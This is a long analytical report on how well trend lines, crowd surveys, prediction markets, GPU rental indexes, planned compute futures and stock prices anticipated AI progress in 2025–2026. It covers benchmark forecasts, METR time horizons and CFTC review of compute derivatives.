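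This forecast got the direction right months before the break, but it included no date or estimate of how far the loss would fall. The chip count also didn't reflect the two years of research that OpenAI had yet to apply. Brockman's remarks about Spud were the clearest public hint of that research, and they came only around the time of the break.

The loss figures would have been the most useful indicator, and people inside the companies had them. In August 2026, before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic had an internal model whose loss was within 0.001 of Fable 5.2's. People outside the companies didn't learn until November what had been happening at OpenAI since February.

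A prediction market could not easily have conveyed this information. A contract on OpenAI's pretraining loss could not have paid out while the number was secret. The monthly Arena contracts pay out based on rank, and OpenAI's price for June collapsed that spring while its pretraining loss was falling at the new pace. The price of the Olympiad contract rose in the same months, but it had so few traders and such an odd rule that the rise is no evidence that anyone knew about the pretraining progress. Chip rental prices might react to larger training runs, but not to better methods.

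### A wrong model or missing data

The forecasting miss in 2026 has two possible explanations. Forecasts from inputs may fail because they assume steady algorithmic progress, when it can stall for two years and then arrive all at once. Or the scaling law may have been right, and outsiders only lacked OpenAI's private figures for computing power, data and efficiency.

The defense of the scaling law can become circular. Analysts measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computing power a model needed to reach its loss. If they calculate efficiency from the 2026 losses and put it back into the equation, the equation will fit whatever happened. The equation makes a prediction only if the efficiency figure predates the model.

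OpenAI's record would allow a proper test. An analyst who knew each model's parameter count, training tokens and compute could fit the constants to the models released before February 2026 and predict the losses of the later ones. If those predictions came close, missing data would be the main problem. If the later models had much lower losses than predicted, the difference would measure how far OpenAI's methods had improved. The independent evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to embed in their companies could run this test without publishing the inputs.

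More disclosure would help outsiders in the meantime, but loss figures would be less useful for forecasting if companies had a reason to distort them. Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss would give them one. Kaplan objects that a developer could then make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers do not pay for low loss.

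Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. If the loss of released models keeps falling from Astra's 0.761 at the 2026 pace, it will enter that range in spring 2027. At the earlier pace, it would enter the range in summer 2029. If OpenAI was mainly catching up after two lost years, the pace should slow once the company has used up its accumulated research and spare computing power.

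A forecaster could have predicted capability well over this period by ignoring the inputs and extending the ECI trend. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since spring 2024. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that trend gives about 170 by late November 2026, three points below the actual best score.

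## Crowd forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026

People who forecast benchmark scores can start from the trend in past scores and adjust it for anything else they know, such as which models are coming or how easy a benchmark is to train for. If that knowledge is useful, their forecasts should be more accurate than simply extending the trend.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade each other. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century.

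The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. AI improved much faster than most participants had expected. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved, including the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
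| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average of four, with the Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated group should average about 50 percent over many questions. If the four questions were independent, such a group would average as low as the superforecasters did about one time in 1,000, and as low as the experts did about one time in 25. But all four questions depended on the same improvement in language models, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four.

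Participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may reflect optimism about their own subjects as much as insight into language models.

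Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or statistics that barely moved, so the success of the no-change rule does not carry over to AI benchmarks.

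### The survey for the end of 2025

Starting in late 2024, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, reports that 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
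|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks other than RE-Bench, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 40 for a forecast of no change. RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 1 is the level of human experts.

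The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final score before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterward. These errors happened to offset each other in the combined forecast. The 24 percent and the final score are also not directly comparable, because OpenAI reported the first and Epoch AI the second. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored 18.7 percent at best.

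Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely reasons why the Cybench forecasts were too low. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating the trend in its scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because forecasters knew that companies train their models to do well on it.

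On OSWorld, cautious forecasters thought that models would struggle to read the screen, but models can do many of the tasks without reading it. The benchmark's developers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from different versions of the test.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that contained it was 86 to 87 percent on three of the five benchmarks, 77 percent on FrontierMath, and 70 percent on Cybench. Overall, respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been.

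The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of the revenue ranges contained the answer. The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these resolved, all to Yes. The median probabilities were 60, 30 and 65 percent, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

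### Two trend lines from December 2024

A forecaster in December 2024 could have extrapolated each benchmark's past scores with a straight line or a logistic trend. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points every month, while a logistic trend adds the same amount to the log-odds and so flattens as the score approaches 100 percent.

OSWorld reported a best score of 12.2 percent at its release in April 2024. By mid-December, the best score was 24.5 percent. The log-odds had risen from −1.97 to −1.13 in eight months, or by 0.106 a month. At that pace, they would reach 0.19 after another 12.5 months, which is a score of 55 percent. On Cybench, the best score doubled from 17.5 percent at its release in August 2024 to 35 percent four months later.

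| Benchmark | Straight line | Logistic trend | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 44% | 55% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 90% | 91% | 62% | 82% |

The crowd's forecast was closer to the actual score on OSWorld, but both trends were closer on Cybench. Each trend rests on only two scores, but the Cybench result does not depend on their exact dates. If the score had taken five months to double instead of four, the two trends would have given 79 and 85 percent, much closer than the crowd's 62 percent. This supports Epoch AI's explanation that forecasters went wrong on Cybench by not extending the trend.

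Judgment helps in cases like FrontierMath. The top score rose from 2 to 24 percent within weeks of the benchmark's release, so either kind of trend line would have reached about 100 percent long before the end of 2025. Forecasters correctly expected that the jump from o3 would not repeat every month.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 were more consistently too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked predictions from the previous 18 months. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, and is on a panel of forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about AI.

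| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed 80 percent of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

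Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025. At least eight months earlier, AI Digest's respondents had correctly expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025. Most of the later forecasters predicted a lower score, even though they had more information and a longer deadline, so the makeup of the respondents can matter more than the date of the survey.

A simple trend would also have done better than Todd's forecast. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, puts the best FrontierMath score at about 10 percent at the start of 2025 and 25 percent in October. A straight line through those two figures gives 50 percent for the end of 2026, and a logistic trend gives 68 percent. Both are far below 94 percent but miss by much less than Todd's forecast, though they use two more months of data.

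According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and the leaders of AI companies came closest. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predict for six months' time happens in six to 18 months, so even their forecasts can be a year too early.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is arguably the least wrong forecast. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described, so a year of progress in the scenario took 13 to 17 months. However, it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate that month was around $65 billion.

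This ranking is weak evidence about who will be right next time. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Company leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. They know about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors expect fast progress.

The largest errors concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, on the assumption that new problems would prove much harder than those with known answers, like the ones in FrontierMath.

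### An ECI of 169 and a 24-hour task

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had come third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Cotra had overestimated progress in 2025 on almost every benchmark, with FrontierMath the main exception. Cotra's median forecast for the best ECI score at the end of 2026 was 169. At the time of the forecast, the best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year.

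The forecast therefore just extended the trend by about a year. A line drawn from the release date of the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, gives 171 for the end of December. By late November, the best score was 173. Both forecasts were slightly low, but the difference between them means little because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an error range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro's score.

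Cotra also forecast METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, the record was 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours.

This forecast depended on the choice of trend. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, the record would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026. At the four-month doubling time in more recent data, it would reach about 47 hours. Cotra's figure lies between the two and implies doubling every 5.7 months.

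Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. But Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was clearly too low.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a later estimate by Todd that the best models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring it directly. In the models METR had tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. If the 50 percent horizon grows at the same rate, Cotra's forecast of 15 more ECI points implied three doublings, or 39 hours. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was therefore too cautious even given Cotra's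 own ECI forecast.

In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published Cotra's check on ten more concrete predictions. AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organizing events. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. The tasks had to be easy to describe, which probably made them easier for AI.

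Naam objects that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Using figures from inside the companies, Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The objection matters for predicting the effects of AI, but it does not make the forecasts more accurate, because they were about the benchmark.

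### Betting on a benchmark score

None of these forecasts came from a real-money market, so they cannot show whether market prices would have been more accurate. The closest contract, Polymarket's small market on the top Arena score at the end of 2026, has not resolved, and a single result will not establish the market's accuracy.

The payout of a contract on METR's time horizon would depend partly on METR's methods. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Such a correction could turn a winning Yes share on a 24-hour horizon into a losing one without any change in the models.

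Human completion times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that an error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind an estimate of 24 hours could then be anywhere from 10 to 55 hours. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so a contract on the doubling time would measure progress more reliably than one on a particular horizon length.

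### Why the forecasts were too low

Progress did speed up, but most of these forecasters could have known about it. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. Participants in the 2022 tournament can be excused for missing this change, since they could not have seen it in any data. By 2025 the faster trend was visible, and forecasters had to decide whether it would last.

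Todd admits to often picking a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the ECI now rises by 15.5 points a year, up from about 8 before the trend changed, the halfway rate is about 12. A forecast using that rate would be 7 points too low after two years, or about half a year of progress at the new rate. Cotra made a similar compromise when forecasting the time horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to believe in the speed-up. Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon took 21 months to grow tenfold, from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40, and most of that growth was over the easier lengths.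 In the next 14 months, it grew 18-fold over the harder lengths, or at least sevenfold if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is near the bottom of its range.

It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but warned that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

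OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. The sudden acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss did not produce a similar jump in the index. A new speed-up can explain why Cotra's ECI forecast was a few points low, but not why AI reached 94 percent on FrontierMath when Todd expected 32.

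Part of that larger miss was specific to mathematics. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the ECI overall but 170 on a version that uses only math benchmarks. Cotra had estimated that a model with an ECI of 169 would score about 85 percent on FrontierMath. Someone who forecast general capability correctly could therefore still have underestimated performance in mathematics.

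People also misjudge the pace of progress when they think in percentages. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. In log-odds, the two steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent is only 0.20. Forecasters who think in percentage points will therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks where models have just begun to score.

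Near the top of the scale, the limit of 100 percent leaves less room for a forecast to be too low: a forecast of 88 percent can be at most 12 points too low but up to 88 points too high. SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88 percent, was the only benchmark in the 2025 survey that the crowd overestimated. Forecasters also underestimated revenue and time horizons, which have no upper limit, so the cap cannot be the main reason their forecasts were too low.

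Lack of effort explains some of the errors. A few of AI Digest's respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest score that its developers thought possible, and some who gave low forecasts described them as naive guesses. A market would give people a reason to check such details. But the superforecasters of 2022, who were known for careful forecasting, did worse on AI than the specialists, and Manifold's traders moved away from the right answer in the months before the 2025 Olympiad. More care would probably have prevented the error on Cybench, because the trend was easy to look up, but probably not the error on mathematical research, which had no trend to extend.

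## Rental prices for AI chips and the planned futures on them

Companies that need more AI chips than they own rent them by the hour. The rent is the price of using computing power, so it is a market signal about supply. The main chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), especially the H100 and H200 and the newer, faster B200 and B300 from the Blackwell generation. Startups now publish indexes of these rents, and exchanges plan to list futures on the indexes.

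### What a rental index measures

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures in the US, writes in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that private deals seem to account for most of the market's value. The parties seldom disclose the price, so index providers have to rely on other price data. *Kripto türevleri yapay zeka hesaplama gücü piyasasına erken girdi*, a Turkish report on a note by Bernstein analysts, says that the startup Silicon Data collects about 150,000 price records a day from 50 to 100 platforms in 50 regions. Its rival Ornn also arranges rentals between data centers and startups, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, so it may know some prices that outsiders cannot see. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes separate prices for on-demand access and for commitments of months or years.

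These choices matter because the same chip rents at many different prices. The table shows hourly H100 rental prices from two machine-learning papers that list cloud prices, *Spotlight* (2026) and *AquiLLM* (2026), and from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Type of H100 price | Date in 2026 | Per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand, average of three large clouds | June | $10.08 | *Spotlight* |
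| Spot capacity at the same clouds | June | $2.87 | *Spotlight* |
| On demand at a specialist cloud | September | $1.99–3.49 | *AquiLLM* |
| Advertised rates, median of 36 listings | October | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Transactions at specialist clouds | October | $2.74 | EconoTimes |

Spot capacity is cheap because the provider can take it back at short notice. Advertised rates were 29 percent above transaction prices in October, probably in part because customers negotiate discounts.

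Indexes can differ even more for newer chips. In late November, the startup Liquid Compute put the B300 at $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A few days later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed it at $10.85.

Whether rents rise or fall can also depend on what customers rent. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for B300s and GB300s, which contain the same generation of chip, fell 10 percent in November. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips to others, replied that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large blocks with fast networks. Both could be right, since a large training run needs thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, and many smaller jobs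 do not.

### Rents since 2024

An H100 cost $8 an hour to rent in early 2024, when chips were scarce, and less than $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) used Kalshi's prices to estimate that the hourly rent rose from about $1.70 in March 2026 to about $2.75 in August.

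Rental prices for Blackwell chips doubled between February and late May 2026, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. This is roughly consistent with the 48 percent rise reported for February to April, since doubling at a steady pace over three and a half months implies a 49 percent rise in the first two. The B200's rental price reached a record $7.39 by mid-July. On Ornn's index, it fell 13 percent in the four weeks to 17 August, when it stood at $6.17.

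Prices for some chips rose again after the summer decline. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Ornn's price for the older H200 rose from $4.99 in mid-August to $6.53 late in the year. On Liquid Compute's index, the B300 rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19.

### A future on one month's rent

The exchange company CME Group plans two futures, one on Silicon Data's H100 index and one on its B200 index. The terms appear in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month (8,760 hours in a year divided by 12). CME would settle it in cash:

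buyer's gain = 730 × (final index price − agreed price)

Suppose a startup expects to rent 100 H100s next March and buys 100 March contracts at $2.80. If the index ends at $3.30, each contract pays 730 × $0.50, or $365, for a total of $36,500. If the startup's own rent has also risen by 50 cents an hour, it pays $36,500 more for its 73,000 hours, which the contracts offset exactly. If the index ends at $2.40 instead, the startup loses $29,200 on the contracts but pays less rent. The contracts protect the startup only to the extent that its rent moves with the index. If its provider charges $1 more while the index rises by 50 cents, the contracts cover half of the increase.

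CME would list contracts for 36 consecutive months, which would give forecasters prices for computing power up to three years ahead. But oil futures, which are much more heavily traded, have been barely more accurate at predicting oil prices a year ahead than assuming no change.

On 19 May 2026, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, announced a rival contract that will use Ornn's index. A third company, Architect, already lists compute contracts on an exchange in Bermuda, outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. These contracts never expire, so their prices give no forecast for a particular date. When a contract trades above the index, buyers make regular payments to sellers, which pulls the price back towards the index.

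### The regulator's review

CME hoped to start trading on 5 October 2026. US law allows an exchange to list only futures that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and in August the CFTC asked the public whether a contract on chip rents could meet this standard. It noted that some indexes rely on posted rates that the chip providers set themselves.

Suppose an index is the simple average of 36 posted rates. A provider that raises its rate by $1 raises the index by 2.8 cents. If the provider also holds 10,000 CME contracts, it gains about $203,000, and the higher posted rate costs it little if most of its customers pay negotiated prices. The index's publisher could use the median or count only completed deals, but the CFTC also asked about providers that might time their deals or move them to a platform that the index counts.

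On 21 September, the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell, The Information) reports the same delay. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October. The CFTC has since decided to extend the review by at least 60 days, so trading can start in early 2027 at the earliest, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, which cites the Financial Times. As of early December, neither CME's nor ICE's futures have begun trading, so they have no volume, and no prices to compare with later rents.

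CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, asked why the exchange's contract needed a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). Later, in September, the Trump administration ordered Kalshi to scrap its AI price tracker over national security concerns (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026, *Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker*).

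### Kalshi's contracts and forward curve

In August 2026, Kalshi had contracts on the rental prices of five chips and used Ornn's index to decide their outcomes. One paid $1 if the average H200 rental price in August was above $5. Roberts (2026) reports in *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* that a Yes share cost 30 cents on 6 August.

We can estimate the expected rent from several such contracts with different thresholds. Suppose Yes costs 95 cents for a rent above $4, 30 cents above $5 and 5 cents above $6. Traders then see a 5 percent chance of a rent below $4, 65 percent between $4 and $5, 25 percent between $5 and $6, and 5 percent above $6. If we use rents of $3.50, $4.50, $5.50 and $6.50 for these four ranges, the expected rent is $4.80. Doing the same for each later month produces a forward curve, a line of expected prices by date. In July, Kalshi published such curves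 for the B200, H200 and A100, based on its weekly and monthly contracts. Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* explains that nobody can trade the curve.

These markets are tiny, with $4.4 million in volume on Kalshi's chip contracts and $285,000 on Polymarket's through 27 July. Denk and Shehdula (2026), of the data company Allium, tested whether the prices predicted future rents or followed current ones. Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026) reports their results for six weekly B200 markets. Two days before the markets ended, Kalshi's forecasts were within 2.2 percent of the current rent but missed the final rent by a median of 10 percent, so traders were in effect forecasting no change.

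Six markets are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the size of the misses is odd. If the rental price moved randomly by about 10 percent every two days, it would typically move by about 37 percent in four weeks (10 × √14). In the four weeks to 17 August, the B200's price changed by only 13 percent, and the H200's ended where it started. Some of the short-term movement may therefore be noise in an index based on few transactions.

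On 17 August, when the H200 rented for $4.99, Polymarket's traders gave its price a 60 percent chance of ending the year below $5.00. The price later rose to $6.53, and it would have to fall by 23 percent from there to end the year below $5.00.

### Scarce chips or useful chips

Even an accurate forecast of rents would be hard to interpret. Suppose providers rent out 100,000 chips at $4 an hour, and customers spend $400,000 an hour in total regardless of the price. The rent can rise to $5 in two ways:

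- A factory problem takes 20,000 chips off the market. Customers spend the same $400,000 on 80,000 chips.
- A better model makes chips more useful. Customers now spend $500,000 an hour on the same 100,000 chips.

In the first case, AI developers have 20 percent less computing power, which should slow progress. In the second, progress caused the higher rent.

Better AI can also lower rents. Suppose a new method lets each chip do twice as much work, so each task costs half as much at the same rent. If customers then order 2.8 times as much work, they need 1.4 times as many chip-hours and the rent rises. If they order only 1.4 times as much, they need 30 percent fewer chip-hours and the rent falls.

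Some changes in rental prices have nothing to do with AI's abilities. In November, the US government tightened export rules that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in other Asian countries. Data centers there began offering their unused capacity to American customers, and the B300's rental price fell by 7 percent. Liquid Compute's chief executive attributed the fall to this temporary increase in supply. It probably did not reflect weakening demand for AI.

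### Adding the quantity

A forecaster who also knows how many chips are in use can rule out some explanations. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Assume that the total in use has grown at the same rate since 2024. The growth in demand, meaning how much more computing power customers would use at an unchanged price, is then:

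growth in demand = growth in quantity × (growth in price)^e

Here e measures how strongly customers react to price. If e is 1, their total spending does not depend on the price, as in the example above. They react less if e is 0.5 and more if it is 2.

| Period | Rent | Computing power in use | Demand if e = 0.5 | Demand if e = 1 | Demand if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 to late 2025 (H100) | × 0.25 | × 5 | × 2.5 | × 1.25 | × 0.3 |
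| November 2025 to November 2026 (B300) | × 1.58 | × 2.5 | × 3.1 | × 4.0 | × 6.2 |

In the second period, both price and quantity rose, so demand must have grown whatever the value of e. A shrinking supply of chips cannot explain the higher rents. In the first period, the price fell while the quantity rose, so supply clearly grew, but demand may have more than doubled or fallen by two thirds.

The result also depends on how one measures quantity. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates the capacity to run AI agents, which has grown faster because newer chips are especially good at running agents. With a factor of 4.6 instead of 2.5, the estimate for e = 1 in the second period becomes 7.3.

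Demand for AI chips can grow strongly even if models aren't improving. Armani points out that chipmakers and cloud providers invest in AI developers that then buy their products, so demand can rise because investors are supplying more money. Customers may also rent early because they fear a shortage. Figures on developers' revenue from their own users would help separate these explanations.

### Do rents lead AI progress?

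Rental prices for AI chips could plausibly indicate AI progress. Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which the CFTC quotes, argues that rents reflect the value of training and running models as well as the cost of data centers. If developers expect their next models to be much better, they may rent more chips in advance, and outsiders would see rents rise before the models come out.

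Falling rental prices have not coincided with slower AI progress since 2024. The rental price of an H100 fell by more than three quarters between early 2024 and late 2025. During that time, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before, and AI reached the gold threshold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

The events of 2026 support the claim less than they first seem to. Blackwell rents began to double in February, the month in which METR places the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and outsiders did not learn about the loss until November. Larger training runs may have helped push rents up, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April, describes strong demand for many uses, including running finished models. The best ECI score in late November was also only about three points above its earlier trend, so no comparable jump in capability had followed the doubling of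 rents.

Long contracts are one reason to expect a weak link between rental prices and AI progress. The largest developers train mostly on chips they own or have reserved for long periods. Sen reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029, with payments expected to reach $3.1 billion a month. At $10 per chip per hour, $3.1 billion would rent about 425,000 chips for a full month. A spot index covers the small customers' market much better than it covers deals like this one.

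The two markets are connected because a company can rent out chips it would otherwise use for training. Musk wants to rent chips from others to run the chatbot Grok so that SpaceX can use more of its own for training. But he has reportedly told engineers to prioritize revenue per GPU over benchmark performance. If other companies did the same, high rents would slow their progress by drawing chips away from training.

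A new chip can also lower the rental prices of older ones when demand for AI hasn't changed. In October, Silicon Data's prices were $5.86 for the B200 and $2.77 for the H100. If customers care only about the cost of the work, a B200 must do about 2.1 times as much work per hour as an H100. Suppose Nvidia releases a chip twice as fast as the B200 and providers rent it out at $8. These customers would then pay at most $4 for a B200 and $1.90 for an H100, so both indexes would fall by almost a third. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the gap between chip generations at 18 to 24 months, so CME's longest contracts would often track a chip at least one generation behind the best available.

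Much of the enthusiasm for rental prices comes from companies that sell the price data or earn money from trading. CME Group (2026) promised "a window into future AI spending" when it announced its futures. That promise is more plausible than a claim about AI capability would be, but CME earns a fee on every trade. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, Ornn earns money from the market it measures, and Liquid Compute wants to open an exchange.

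A proper test would compare forecasts of the ECI based only on its past trend with forecasts that also use rents. Since early 2024, H100 rents have had one long fall and one long rise, so the test would have about two independent cases.

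## Stock and bond prices around model releases

Few people trade contracts on chip rents or AI leaderboards, but many more own shares in the companies that make chips and models, and US government bonds trade in one of the most liquid markets in the world. If investors expect AI to change profits or economic growth, news about AI should move stock and bond prices. Economists look for such moves with event studies, which compare price changes around a set of dates with those on other days.

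### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 26 December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone could download. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, seven days after R1 and 32 days after V3. The company lost more than $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

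According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), investors were reacting to R1's low cost and its performance, which roughly matched that of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek put the cost of training its base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were about $79 million. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1's preview version.

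R1's abilities and price were public by 20 January. US stock markets were closed that day for a public holiday, then traded for four days before Nvidia's fall. The main change over those days was in how many people had heard of DeepSeek. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store by 27 January.

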